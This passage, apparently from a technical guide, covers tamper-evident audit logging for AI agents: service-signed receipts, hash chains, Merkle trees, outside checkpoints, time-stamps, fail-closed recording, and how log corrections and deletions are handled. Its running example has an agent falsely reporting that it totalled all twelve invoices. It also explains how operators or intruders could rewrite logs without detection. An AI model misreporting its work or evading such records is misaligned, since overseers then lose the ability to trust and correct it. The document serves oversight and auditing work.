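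A dishonest recorder can leave out an event and number the remaining entries without a gap. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no method can prevent this while one organization controls all the records. If several organizations keep their own, contradictions between the records may reveal the omission. Under the design in *HANSARD*, an investigator could therefore name a responsible party only with support from independent recorders in different organizations. The design is still only a proposal, and it is not yet clear whether a busy system could record at all five points without excessive overhead.

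### Receipts from the service that receives the action

A mail server can record that it received a message even if the agent's log omits it. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes Sello, a system in which services like this one sign receipts for agents' requests.

The agent's owner gives it an authorization token that includes the owner's public encryption key. When the agent asks a mail server to send a message, the server checks the token and carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output. The server encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and submits it to a public append-only log. The owner later uses a fingerprint of the token to look up the receipts.

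Neither the agent nor its operator has the server's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. In tests on a laptop, producing a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking it took about 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt was less than half a kilobyte because it contains fingerprints instead of the message.

Suppose the agent sent twenty emails and the public log returns ten receipts. The owner can confirm that each of the ten has a valid signature and is in the log, but these checks don't reveal that ten more exist. The log's operator may be hiding them, or the log's search index may have missed them. The owner may also have searched the wrong log. Figuera describes three remedies:

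- The log signs a statement that its answer includes every matching receipt up to a certain point.
- The owner downloads the whole log and searches it, which is expensive but doesn't depend on the log's search function.
- Services submit each receipt to several independent logs, and the owner searches all of them.

All three concern receipts that a service submitted. If the agent deletes a file on its own computer, no outside service is involved, so there is no receipt. The owner can't tell from an empty result whether the agent did nothing or acted outside the participating services. Figuera suggests that selected services could send receipts at regular intervals even when the agent is idle, so that a missing receipt would be suspicious, but Sello doesn't yet do this.

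The largest obstacle is that no services use the system. Figuera acknowledges that in 2026 they have no reason to. This could change if a regulator required receipts, if payment depended on them, or if customers would pay more for services that issue them.

### Rules for which entries should exist

An auditor can also look for omissions by working out which entries a run should have produced. In *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, Wu and Zhang (2026) ask the operator to write rules in advance stating which events require a record, who must supply it and when it is due.

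Their main example is a request to disable an account that software uses to sign in. If the system refuses the request, four records are due: the original request, the exact command, the decision and the refusal. No result is due because the command never ran. If the system sends the command, seven records are due, including a final result from the service that manages the account.

In one version of the example, the system sends the command at time 7 and the final result is due by time 30. A status report at time 12 lists the outcome as unknown, which satisfies the rule requiring a status report but not the rule requiring a final result. At time 31 the result still hasn't arrived, so the auditor classifies the account of the run as INCOMPLETE. The result arrives at time 40, and at time 41 the auditor can change the classification to COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE, but the missed deadline stays in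 the report.

The auditor uses a third label, UNKNOWN, when the evidence supports neither conclusion. For example, one attempt to disable the account may be fully documented while nobody knows how many attempts there were. The auditor then labels the record of that attempt complete and the record of the whole set UNKNOWN.

Wu and Zhang also distinguish three claims an auditor might make about a missing record. The first, that one search did not find it, proves little. To say that the record is absent from everything available, the auditor needs to know that the search covered every place it could be. To say that it did not arrive on time, the auditor also needs a history of what arrived and what has since been deleted.

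For the invoice agent, the rules might require an approval for each outside email and a successful result for each of the twelve files. The log would fail this check because it has no successful result for the twelfth file. But the auditor needs an independent source for the events that trigger the rules. If the harness omits both an email and its approval, the remaining entries look complete, but the mail server's count would show that another approval should exist. Wu and Zhang warn against building the list of expected records from the records that arrived. Their examples are all invented, and they note that an account can satisfy every rule even if the rules leave out something important.

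### Who should be the second writer

Patent tribunals look for support from someone other than the inventor. An agent's operator can similarly look for support from several sources other than the agent, which see different parts of a run.

| Second writer | What it could see of the invoice run | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Requests to the model, the script, its exit code and any changed files | What happened inside the mail server |
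| The model provider | Every request and reply, including tool outputs as the harness sent them | Whether the script really produced those outputs |
| The mail server | The email it received, and when | The invoices, the script and the reasoning text |
| An outside evaluator | Whatever the operator gives it access to | Everything else |

The operator can see the most and can set up a ledger without anyone's help. Such a ledger is enough for an operator that wants to check a harness from someone else, as a company using SWE-agent might, but it won't reassure a customer who suspects the operator. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest, because whoever owns the ledger's database can remove its protections and delete rows. Zorz similarly points out that when a vendor acts as its own witness, the customer learns nothing, even though the vendor may be satisfied.

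The model provider has its own copy of the model calls, which the operator can't edit. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in their main GPT-5.5 test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. In the later runs with cline and opencode, they could retrieve only 426 of 584, although these also matched. An operator that wants to rely on these copies should find out beforehand which calls the provider keeps and for how long. The provider may also have a stake in a dispute, because its reputation is at risk if the model misbehaved. Some providers also make the harness. When OpenAI's Codex runs an OpenAI model, the harness's log and the provider's copy depend on the same company.

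A receiving service is usually independent of the agent, but it may have a stake in a dispute over what happened. If a bookkeeper never gets an email, the mail company has a reason to claim that it delivered the message. A service might also issue false receipts to help the operator. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, but this only works if the action involved more than one.

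An outside evaluator may have no stake in how a particular run turns out but still want to keep the company that pays it as a client. The developer of halo-record, the tool Zorz describes, plans to fund it by selling a service that holds customers' entry counts and hashes. Such a service protects privacy because it receives very little information about the data, but it can't verify whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it. It would need its own ledger to do that, which in the invoice example would include the bookkeeper's email and the contents of the invoices.

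Some falsehoods would get past most of these parties. Suppose the harness kept the error for the twelfth invoice out of both the log and the model's input. The provider's copy would show twelve successful totals, and the mail server's receipt would show only that an email went out. To find the error, someone would have to record the script's printed output before it reached the harness, but the monitor that Dai and colleagues built saves only the exit code.

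## Writing, dating and sealing entries at the time

A second writer can still lose entries if its computer crashes at the wrong moment. Whether an auditor can notice the loss depends on when the software writes each entry and how it protects the entry afterwards.

### What a crash leaves behind

When the agent in the invoice run sends its email, the harness could write the log entry before it passes the request to the mail server, after the server replies, or in the background while the run continues.

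| When the harness writes the entry | What a crash can leave | What an auditor may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | An entry for an email that never went out | The agent sent the email |
| After the action | An email with no entry | The agent sent nothing |
| In the background | Several actions with no entries, because the newest entries were still in memory | The run ended earlier than it did |

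Writing one entry for the request and a second for the result removes most of the confusion. If a crash leaves only the first, the auditor knows the outcome is uncertain and can check the mail server.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes rules of this kind. The first version, from March 2026, had no rule about when to write an entry, so a log written entirely afterwards could conform to it. The August revision adds a field that records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. If the software refuses an action or refers it to a person, it must record that decision beforehand. In systems that are high-risk under the EU's AI Act, it must also write an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, and should write a second entry for the result. After a crash, the restarted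 agent must add an entry that documents the gap. A November revision adds signed statements of completeness, as Shaw notes in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026).

The draft forbids software from marking a late entry as an early one, but a reader can't tell from the timing field alone whether an entry was marked correctly.

Saving evidence after an action can also leave the action unresolved. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested a system that sends a tool action before saving the evidence. When Xu made the save fail, 75 of 100 trials on each platform ended with missing evidence and an action that the software could not mark as finished.

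An entry reported as saved may still be lost in a crash, because operating systems often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that software that confirms a decision before saving its record can't guarantee that the record will survive. Beshane's prototype therefore issues a signed receipt that states whether the record had reached the disk.

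Waiting for the disk slows a busy service considerably. With four workers, it cut the prototype's throughput from 27,193 requests per second to about 242. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, largely because requests had to queue; with one worker it was about 4 milliseconds. Either delay would hardly matter for a single agent, since its model usually takes at least a second to respond.

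### Refusing to act when logging fails

Software that must write an entry before each action also needs a rule for when it can't write one. It can fail closed, refusing the action, or fail open, letting the action proceed without the usual entry.

Shaw tested a fail-closed design in Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. Oathpost adds each decision to a hash chain in a database and waits for confirmation that the entry is on disk before sending the decision to the software that runs the agent. If any step fails, it sends an error instead.

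Shaw deliberately caused 13 kinds of fault, including a database crash, a full disk and a broken network connection. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests per second, and most faults lasted 20 seconds. Shaw did five runs for each fault and five without any, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. The test client kept its own list of the answers it received, and a separate program compared that list with the chain.

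Every decision that reached the client appeared in the chain exactly once, and every chain passed verification. But because Shaw triggered most faults only five times, the result doesn't rule out rare losses.

To check that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw repeated the database crash with a weaker setting that let the database confirm entries before they reached the disk. Across five runs, seven decisions that the client had received were missing from the chains, at least one in each run. All five chains still passed verification because the crash had removed only their newest entries.

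The fail-closed rule made the agent's tools much less available during faults. While the database was down, about 90% of requests from the fail-closed agent received no decision. When Shaw added a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction to the database connection, 88% received no decision, because each new entry needs several exchanges with the database and the next entry has to wait for them to finish. Service usually resumed within a second of the repair, and always within five seconds.

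In normal operation, one customer's agents also reached a limit at a median of 58.5 requests per second, above which more than 1% of answers took over half a second. The test ran on a laptop, so a server might do better. Each entry occupied the chain for 13 milliseconds, of which only about 2.5 were spent waiting for the disk. Shaw suggests combining the database exchanges, or letting several entries share one wait for the disk, but tested neither.

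An entry that allows a tool call doesn't prove that the call ran. In 287 cases, the chain contained a decision but the client received no answer. In another 4,548 cases, the answer took more than two seconds, by which time Oathpost's normal client software would have timed out.

Shaw also tested that client software with 17,810 tool calls. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded permission. Fail-open calls still ran during outages, but the client first saved a gap marker, an entry recording that the call had no decision. In 65 cases the service later recorded a decision as well, so an auditor who added up the two kinds of entry would count those calls twice.

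Oathpost fails open by default, so operators have to choose the stricter setting. Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, that lets operators choose the setting for each type of tool. An operator of the invoice agent could block emails during a logging failure but still let the agent read files.

### Making the entry a condition of the action

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) presents K-Veritas, a tool that mainly records computer experiments but can also record agents. The operator first chooses which kinds of action need an entry, such as tool calls, file writes and messages. Each such action may take effect only after its entry is committed to the log.

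Telling an agent to log its own actions doesn't satisfy this rule, because a bug could let the agent act without writing the entry. K-Veritas instead puts a recorder between the agent and its tools. The recorder writes the entry before releasing the action. A separate server signs an opening record that fixes the start time and the list of designated actions. When the session ends, the server signs the final hash.

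The rule covers only designated actions that pass through the recorder. Keita and Homan also accept that software alone can't stop someone who controls the operating system. They report no crash tests of the agent recorder, so there is less evidence for it than for Oathpost.

K-Veritas also addresses selective reporting of experiments. Its server registers every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, and the sealed report gives the total number of runs and the number the researcher kept. This would expose a researcher who made twenty attempts and reported one, unless they ran the other nineteen outside K-Veritas.

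An entry written before an action is useful only if the action taken is the one it describes. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that can hold an agent's action at a gateway until the decision to allow it is on record. While designing an experiment, Arslan found that Janus could apply a person's approval of a payment of 100 to a different proposal for 1,000,000, because it linked the approval to the attempt rather than to the exact proposal. The system's audit had missed the problem because it checked each decision separately, and Arslan's first fix left five ways to bypass it. An approval entry should therefore contain a hash of the exact request, which the software checks again before releasing the action.

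Few designers make an action wait for its entry. Arslan compared Janus with 14 other systems and found four that make actions wait and three that, according to their papers, do not. One of the three is NovaFabric, whose designer says that recording "must never stall or fail the agent".

### A hash chain with three entries

An entry that reaches the disk in time still needs protection from later changes. Three entries from the invoice run might form a hash chain like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64 characters:

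| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the script on the folder | None | 4f1a |
| 2 | Eleven totals adding up to $18,240; one unreadable file | 4f1a | 9c27 |
| 3 | Send an email giving $18,240 as the March total | 9c27 | e60b |

Keita and Homan write the rule as ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁), where eⱼ is the entry, ℓⱼ₋₁ is the previous hash and ‖ means joining the two. Programs also need to use the same field order and format, because the same entry written in two ways would have two different hashes. Sharif's draft specifies a standard format for this reason.

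Suppose somebody changes entry 2 to "twelve totals, no errors". Its hash changes from 9c27 to, say, 71d5, but entry 3 still contains 9c27. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

The editor could then put 71d5 into entry 3. This changes the hash of entry 3 as well, but there is no entry 4 to contain the old value, e60b. The whole chain now verifies, and only someone who kept a copy of e60b can tell that the chain has changed. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that the last entry, which no later entry protects, also contains the verdict on a run. In the invoice run, the last entry is the false report that the agent totalled all twelve invoices.

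Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, credits Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper with originating this method.

### Merkle trees, signatures and checkpoints

An auditor may need to check one entry without receiving the whole log. A dishonest operator could then invent an entry and claim it came from the log. A Merkle tree lets the auditor detect this. For a batch of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To prove an entry belongs to the batch, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes from the tree, and the auditor recalculates the root. A batch of 100 entries requires seven hashes, and a batch of a million requires 20.

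*Agent Flight Recorder* also uses hashes to link each batch to the previous one. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, the value that represents the log so far is

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

where H is the hash function.

A digital signature protects against an outsider who rewrites the chain. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An outsider can recalculate the hashes but can't sign the result without the private key. However, Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that a key holder could sign a false record that no later check would expose. A signature therefore adds little if the auditor doubts the harness and the harness holds the key. K-Veritas keeps its key on a separate server, but the server receives only hashes, so it can't check whether the entries are true.

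A checkpoint is a hash of the log so far that the owner lodges with an outside party to protect against the owner's own tampering. As in Zorz's proposal, if the owner later rewrites the log or cuts it short, it won't match the checkpoint, even if its signatures are valid.

Checkpoints can also reveal conflicting versions of the same log. Suppose a company shows a customer a log in which the office manager approved the email, and shows its insurer a log in which nobody did. Both logs could start with the same entries, and both could pass verification. If the customer and the insurer compare their copies with the same checkpoint, at most one copy will match.

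The protection depends on who holds the checkpoint. *Bounded Loops* rates a hash as weak if it is in the operator's own terminal, better if it is in an append-only build log, and better still if it is countersigned by a service that the run can't reach.

### Entries after a break-in

*Agent Flight Recorder* accepts the point, made by the security researchers Schneier and Kelsey in 1999, that nobody can trust new log entries once an intruder controls the machine that writes them. The intruder can write false entries with correct hashes and, if the key is on the machine, valid signatures.

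Suppose the invoice agent's recorder sends out a checkpoint at 10:01:10 and an intruder takes over the machine at 10:01:30. The entry for the call that started the script, at 10:01:09, is safe because if changed it would no longer match the checkpoint. The entry for the script's error message, at 10:01:14, was genuine when the recorder wrote it, but the intruder can still replace it because no checkpoint covers it yet. The entry for the email, at 10:02:11, may be false from the start.

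Schneier and Kelsey's method partly protects entries like the error message. The machine regularly calculates a new key from the old one, which it then erases. An intruder who steals the current key can't work backwards to forge older entries, but may still be able to delete the newest ones.

Designers can also shorten the time entries spend unsealed. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes an auditing system for groups of agents. Its guarantee does not cover deletions within an unsealed batch, so it relies on short batches and multiple recorders to limit the damage. In Shaw's exported logs, up to several hundred entries at a time had no checkpoint covering them.

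The intruder could be the agent itself, since many agents can run commands, so the recorder and its key should be on a machine the agent can't reach.

### What a time-stamp proves

The operator usually controls the clock that supplies an entry's time, but a time-stamping authority can provide independent evidence of that time. The recorder sends the authority a hash of the entry, not the entry itself, and the authority returns a signed statement containing the hash and the time of receipt.

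A time-stamp proves that an entry existed by the stated time, but not when the recorded event happened or whether the entry is true. An operator could write an entry on Monday about something that supposedly happened the previous Friday and get a genuine time-stamp for Monday.

To set an earliest date, the recorder can include a random number that a public service has just published, like a humidity reading in a notebook. Suppose the first entry in the invoice run contains a number published at 10:01:00, and an authority time-stamps the final hash at 10:02:30. Every later entry depends on the first through the chain, so the recorder must have assembled the whole log within those 90 seconds.

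The two dates set a much narrower window than a notebook witness's signature a week later, but a program can invent a record far faster than a person can. An operator could also write false text in advance and add the public number when it appears, because the dates limit only when someone sealed the entries.

Time-stamps can help an auditor test whether an entry came before its action. If the authority stamps the request at 10:02:10 and the mail server's record shows the message arriving at 10:02:14, the auditor doesn't have to rely on the operator's label. Both outside clocks have to be accurate enough for this comparison, and waiting for the authority delays the action. Sharif's draft recommends outside time-stamps only for deployments at its higher levels of trust. It also suggests comparing log times with those in tools' replies and looking for sudden jumps.

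### The Flight Recorder's tests

*Agent Flight Recorder* measures what each layer of protection adds. It tests the layers on a generated log of 10,000 events that was tampered with at ten positions, including the last two entries. It also tests them on rival versions of the log that share the same beginning.

| Protection | Edits found | Deletions found | Reorderings found | Rival histories found |
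|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, Merkle trees and outside checkpoints | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain detected all edits and deletions except those to the last entry. The Merkle tree detected those too, because the recorder had already stored the original entry's hash in a sealed batch. Only the outside checkpoints detected the rival histories. None of the checks raised a false alarm.

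The first three columns seem to describe a fairly careless attacker. A hash chain reveals an edit in the middle of a log only if the attacker doesn't recalculate the later hashes. An attacker who recalculated them and rebuilt the Merkle trees could produce a consistent log, and the auditor would need an outside checkpoint to detect the edit.

The full recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, about 27 more than the 20.3 that ordinary logging took in the same test, although the paper describes all 48 as added time. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in 100 took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was sealing a batch and signing a checkpoint. The median is far shorter than Beshane's 16 milliseconds, presumably because the recorder did not wait for every entry to reach the disk.

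The main workloads were synthetic, with tool calls generated in proportions based on public documentation and about 15% of them overlapping in time. In a replay of 38 events from five real SWE-agent runs, the full recorder added about 14 microseconds per event. This supports the claim that the overhead is small, but it doesn't show how well the recorder would withstand a real attack or a crash.

### How often to send a checkpoint

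More frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries exposed but cost more. *Agent Flight Recorder* calculates the trade-off for checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and nobody can easily rewrite. If a recorder sends a checkpoint after every n events, and events occur d seconds apart on average, then:

exposed period = n × d

number of checkpoints = total events ÷ n

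With a checkpoint every 100 events (n = 100) and one event per second, up to 100 seconds of entries are exposed. A log of 100,000 events needs 1,000 checkpoints. At the paper's assumed prices, these cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain (about $6.89 each), or $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum (about a quarter of a cent each).

| Events per checkpoint | Exposed period | Checkpoints per 100,000 events | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
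|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | 100 | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The computing work for each checkpoint was measured in 100 transactions on a test network, but the dollar amounts depend on fees and currency prices, which change often. On the cheaper network, cost is a weak reason to leave entries exposed for 17 minutes.

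Counting events works poorly for an agent that is often idle. The invoice run has only seven entries, so a recorder that waits for 100 might not send a checkpoint until after several more runs, perhaps days later. It would be better to set a time limit as well, and to send a checkpoint at the end of every run. The recorder could also send one before releasing an action that is hard to undo, such as a large payment.

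### Where to lodge a checkpoint

*Agent Flight Recorder* compares several places for checkpoints, which differ mainly in whom the auditor has to trust.

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | When it is likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage | A company checking its own agents |
| Time-stamping authority | The authority's key and clock | Two parties that agree on an authority and mainly dispute a date |
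| Transparency log with witnesses | That the log's operator and the witnesses don't collude | Several parties that need to see the same history |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and preserves old records | Parties that never agreed on an intermediary |

Write-once storage lets the operator add data but not change it before a set date. This protects against a careless employee or an intruder who has taken over the harness. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

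A time-stamp from an independent authority doesn't show that a log is the only version. An operator could get time-stamps for two conflicting versions of the log on the same day and later produce whichever suits it. The other party can prevent this by collecting each checkpoint as the operator makes it.

A transparency log is a public, append-only list. Its operator regularly signs a summary of the list, and witnesses check that each new summary extends the previous one before countersigning it. The operator can't show different lists to different people unless enough witnesses cooperate. IETF's *Agent Record* (2026), a draft for recording agents' histories, includes signed checkpoints and independent witnesses, and needs no blockchain or transaction fees. In another IETF draft, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, the agent's operator signs the records and an independent custodian runs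 the transparency log. Both are proposals, so companies that want to use this method still have to agree on a log and find witnesses.

A public blockchain removes the need to agree on a log operator, but the auditor still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. If an operator could name the account after a dispute began, it could keep rival histories under two accounts and reveal only one. Somebody also needs to watch for late checkpoints, because an operator or a network outage can delay them.

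None of these services needs to store the log itself, since a checkpoint is only a hash. If the operator loses the entries, an old checkpoint can show that a log existed, but nobody can recover the entries from it.

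## Correcting, condensing, redacting and deleting entries

A hash chain exposes any change to an old entry, even one made for a good reason. Operators sometimes need to change a log because an entry is wrong, the run has grown too long for the model to read, or the log contains bank details or records that the operator no longer has a right to keep. An auditor has to be able to tell such changes from tampering. Laboratories that test drugs for US regulators have worked under rules about this since the 1970s.

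### Corrections in regulated laboratories

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) covers safety tests, often on animals, that support applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anyone who changes an entry must leave the original readable, give the reason, and sign and date the change when making it. Much the same rules apply to data that an instrument collects automatically. To correct a final report, the study director must issue a signed amendment that identifies the faulty part and explains what was wrong. FindLaw's copy, *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study*, updated in January 2025, has the same wording for the rule on entries.

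The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), a second rule known as Part 11, requires an audit trail, in which software automatically records the date and time whenever somebody creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. A change must not obscure earlier information, and the company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record. This clause doesn't require a reason for the change, so an audit trail could satisfy it without showing why somebody replaced a failing result.

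FDA wrote its guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) after inspectors found more lapses. FDAnews' *FDA Releases Data Integrity Guidance in Q&A Format* quotes the guidance's definition of sound data: attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate (ALCOA). "Attributable" means a reader can tell who made the entry. A correction must meet the same standard and carry the date it was made, not the date of the mistake.

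The European Union is revising its equivalent, Annex 11 of its manufacturing guide for medicines. The 2011 version calls for a documented reason when anyone changes or deletes relevant data. According to *Annex 11 Draft*, regulators published a new draft on July 7, 2025, took comments until October 7 and planned to finish in 2026 or later. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports from an April 2026 conference that they received many comments. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in the newsletter Pharmaceutical Online on November 17, 2026, still called the companion annex on AI a draft, so the new Annex 11 is probably not final either.

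### Backdated forms and torn printouts

FDA's *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), a warning letter to a contract testing laboratory in Hyderabad, describes an August 2025 inspection. On the first day, inspectors saw the laboratory manager sign records and date them March 6. They also found five blank maintenance forms that were already signed and dated.

Staff tried to remove two garbage bags of torn analytical records. For one study, the original data were in the bags, and the official file contained only handwritten values. Staff also recorded results and changes to test methods in personal diaries, and the laboratory had no procedure for controlling or retaining the diaries.

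In September 2023 the laboratory reported that the microbes in a sample were too numerous to count. It then issued two revised reports, on September 30 and November 3, that gave the sample a passing result for the same test date. The company had no investigation or document to justify the change. It told FDA that the sample was not for the US market and that the customer had asked it not to investigate. FDA rejected this explanation. The revised result could conceivably have been right, for example if somebody had mixed up two samples, but nobody could establish that from the records because they contained no reason for the correction.

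Backdating is easier to catch if someone other than the author controls the blank forms. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported a case in which an analyst admitted backdating a worksheet. The reviewer's signature was dated July 29, 2011, but the quality department had not issued the worksheet until July 31. If a separate system numbers each agent run as it starts, the numbers can also help expose backdating, because no genuine entry can be dated before its run's number was issued.

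Figuera similarly uses outside dates for the receipts that services sign. Someone who steals a service's signing key could forge a receipt and date it before the theft. Sello, the receipt system, therefore checks whether the key was still valid when the public log received the receipt, not on the date written in it.

### A correction that leaves the mistake in place

Nobody can strike through a line in an append-only log, so a correction has to be a new entry that points to the old one. In the invoice run, the agent's final report, entry 7, claimed that it had totalled all twelve invoices. Suppose the office manager notices the next morning that one is missing and manages to open it. It is for $1,310, which brings the March total to $19,550. The correction might look like this:

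| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 8, the next day at 09:15:40 |
| Entry corrected | Entry 7, identified by its number and hash |
| Kind of error | False statement by the agent, which the harness recorded correctly |
| Correction | The script read eleven invoices; with the twelfth, the total is $19,550 |
| Reason | The final report ignored the error in entry 4 |
| Evidence | Entry 4 and a fingerprint of the twelfth invoice |
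| Author | Office manager, signed in under her own account |

Corrections should distinguish an agent's misreport from a recording error. If the office manager could overwrite entry 7 with the right total, she would destroy the evidence that the agent had misreported its work. If instead the harness's clock had been an hour fast, the entries' timestamps would be wrong, and the correction should identify the fault as a recording error.

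Entry 5 should continue to show that the bookkeeper received the figure of $18,240, because correcting the log doesn't correct the email. If the office manager sends the right total, her email is a new action and needs its own entry.

An agent could also write corrections, and the author field should then name the model and its version. The operator may want a person to confirm these corrections, since the agent could otherwise explain away its own failures. Software for viewing the log should display every correction beside the original entry, because a reader who searches for the original might not see a correction added later.

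Auditors also need a rule for corrections that lack some of these details. CGS Medicare (2016), which handles claims under the US health insurance program for older people, requires corrections and delayed entries in medical records to be permanently marked as such, with their date and author, and to leave the original content in place. Reviewers must ignore undated or unsigned notes in the margin, even if the claim then fails. An auditor of agent logs could likewise rely on the original entry until somebody supplies a proper correction.

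### When the agent works from a summary

A model can read only a limited amount of text in one request. When a long run approaches that limit, the harness may condense the earlier part. It typically has a model summarize the older messages, then sends the summary in their place with the next request. The agent no longer sees the original messages, so it relies on whatever the summary kept.

Suppose the folder had held two thousand invoices, and the person had written at the start, "Let me check the total before you email it." Halfway through, the harness condenses the conversation into a summary that describes the task as totalling the invoices and emailing the figure. The agent then sends the email without waiting for the person to check the total. An auditor's conclusion will depend on what the log kept.

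| Kept in the log | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|
| The original messages only | The agent ignored an instruction in front of it |
| The summary only | Nobody told the agent to wait |
| Both, without the point of replacement | The agent may or may not have had the instruction when it sent the email |
| Both, with the point of replacement | The summary dropped the instruction before the agent sent the email |

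Only the last log shows that the right repair is to make the harness carry over the user's instructions word for word. The entry for the replacement should identify the messages that the summary replaced, the first request that contained the summary, the model that wrote it, and the instructions that model received. This needn't take much space, because the harness can store each message once and, for every request, list the messages and summaries it included.

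Some harnesses cut old tool outputs without summarizing them, and the log should record these cuts too. The open-source library waxseal, which keeps hash-chained logs for agents, marks very long outputs that it has shortened. Readers can then see that text is missing, but they need another copy to read it.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory may replace original data, such as a tape, with an exact transcript if somebody has dated the transcript and signed to confirm that it is accurate. A summary is not an exact transcript, so it should never be the only version the operator keeps. If the provider has already summarized the reasoning text, however, the operator has no original to keep.

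### Hiding content without hiding the entry

Passwords and access keys can leak from a log, and auditors rarely need their exact values. waxseal can replace them with a placeholder before it calculates the entry's hash, so the secret never reaches its log on disk. Nobody can later recover the missing text or prove what it was, so a good placeholder would describe what it replaced, such as "password for the mail server". waxseal doesn't clean coding tools' own transcripts, and the project advises changing any key that ends up in one.

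Redacting before hashing works badly for an email or a customer record, because an auditor may need the content after an incident. *Agent Flight Recorder* instead splits each event in two. The log holds a short record with the event's number, the hash of its content and some unencrypted details, such as the tool's name and the time. The recorder encrypts the content and stores it elsewhere. Because the hash chain covers only the short records, an auditor can check them for changes without seeing any email.

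Each event has its own encryption key, which the recorder derives in two steps:

Kₜ = HKDF(master, t)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, i)

HKDF is a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key and can't practically be run backwards. The recorder uses it to derive a key Kₜ for batch t from the master secret, then a key kₜ,ᵢ for event i in that batch from Kₜ. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. For each event, the auditor decrypts the content, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the log. A match shows that the operator handed over the content it originally recorded. The three keys don't help the auditor read any other events.

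The scheme depends on the operator's cooperation. If a court orders the operator to hand over Kₜ, whoever receives it can read the whole batch. *Agent Flight Recorder* also leaves the operator and its counterparties to agree on who stores the content and when to disclose it.

A hash can also reveal short or predictable content. If the hidden text is only a whole-dollar amount below $100,000, anyone with the hash can try all 100,000 possibilities in well under a second. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, then encrypting that value along with the content.

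One key per event is also too coarse if a single email contains both the disputed figure and an unrelated customer's bank details. A designer could split the content into fields, each with its own hash and key. Any redacted copy should still show where content is hidden, who hid it and why, and the hash of the hidden part. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests that future systems might use zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an operator prove that an action complied with a rule without revealing the content.

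### Deleting by destroying a key

Storing content separately from the log also lets the operator delete the content and leave the log intact, but finding every backup is difficult. If all the copies are encrypted and the key exists in only one place, the operator can make them all unreadable by destroying the key.

The Flight Recorder's keys suit disclosure better than deletion. An operator that erased the key for one event could derive it again from the master secret. To make the deletion permanent, the operator would have to re-encrypt everything it wanted to keep and then destroy the master secret. A designer who expects deletion requests should give each entry, or each customer, an independent random key. Even then, the operator can't take back a key or a decrypted copy that an auditor already has.

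Losing a key has the same effect as destroying it. Figuera acknowledges that an owner who loses the private key can no longer read any past receipts, and the current design does not provide for a spare. An operator with something to hide could destroy a key and call it an accident. A deletion should therefore produce its own entry, listing the entries affected, the date, the person responsible and the rule or request behind it. The entry should also state whether the operator knew of any complaint or inquiry at the time, because under the misconduct rule that knowledge separated routine deletion from concealment.

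Data protection law can require deletion even when an auditor would prefer a permanent record. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and in many cases people can ask it to erase data about them. Exceptions exist for data the organization needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim, but an operator often has to decide whether to delete a log before it knows whether anyone will bring a claim.

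It is also unsettled how far destroying a key satisfies the law. The encrypted data still exist, and somebody may have kept a copy of the key or may one day break the encryption. The hash and the unencrypted details could also count as personal data if someone can link them to a person. A checkpoint is less of a problem because it summarizes many entries, but an encrypted receipt in a public append-only log may stay indefinitely. A more cautious design keeps names and addresses out of the unencrypted fields and puts nothing about an individual in a public log, even in encrypted form.

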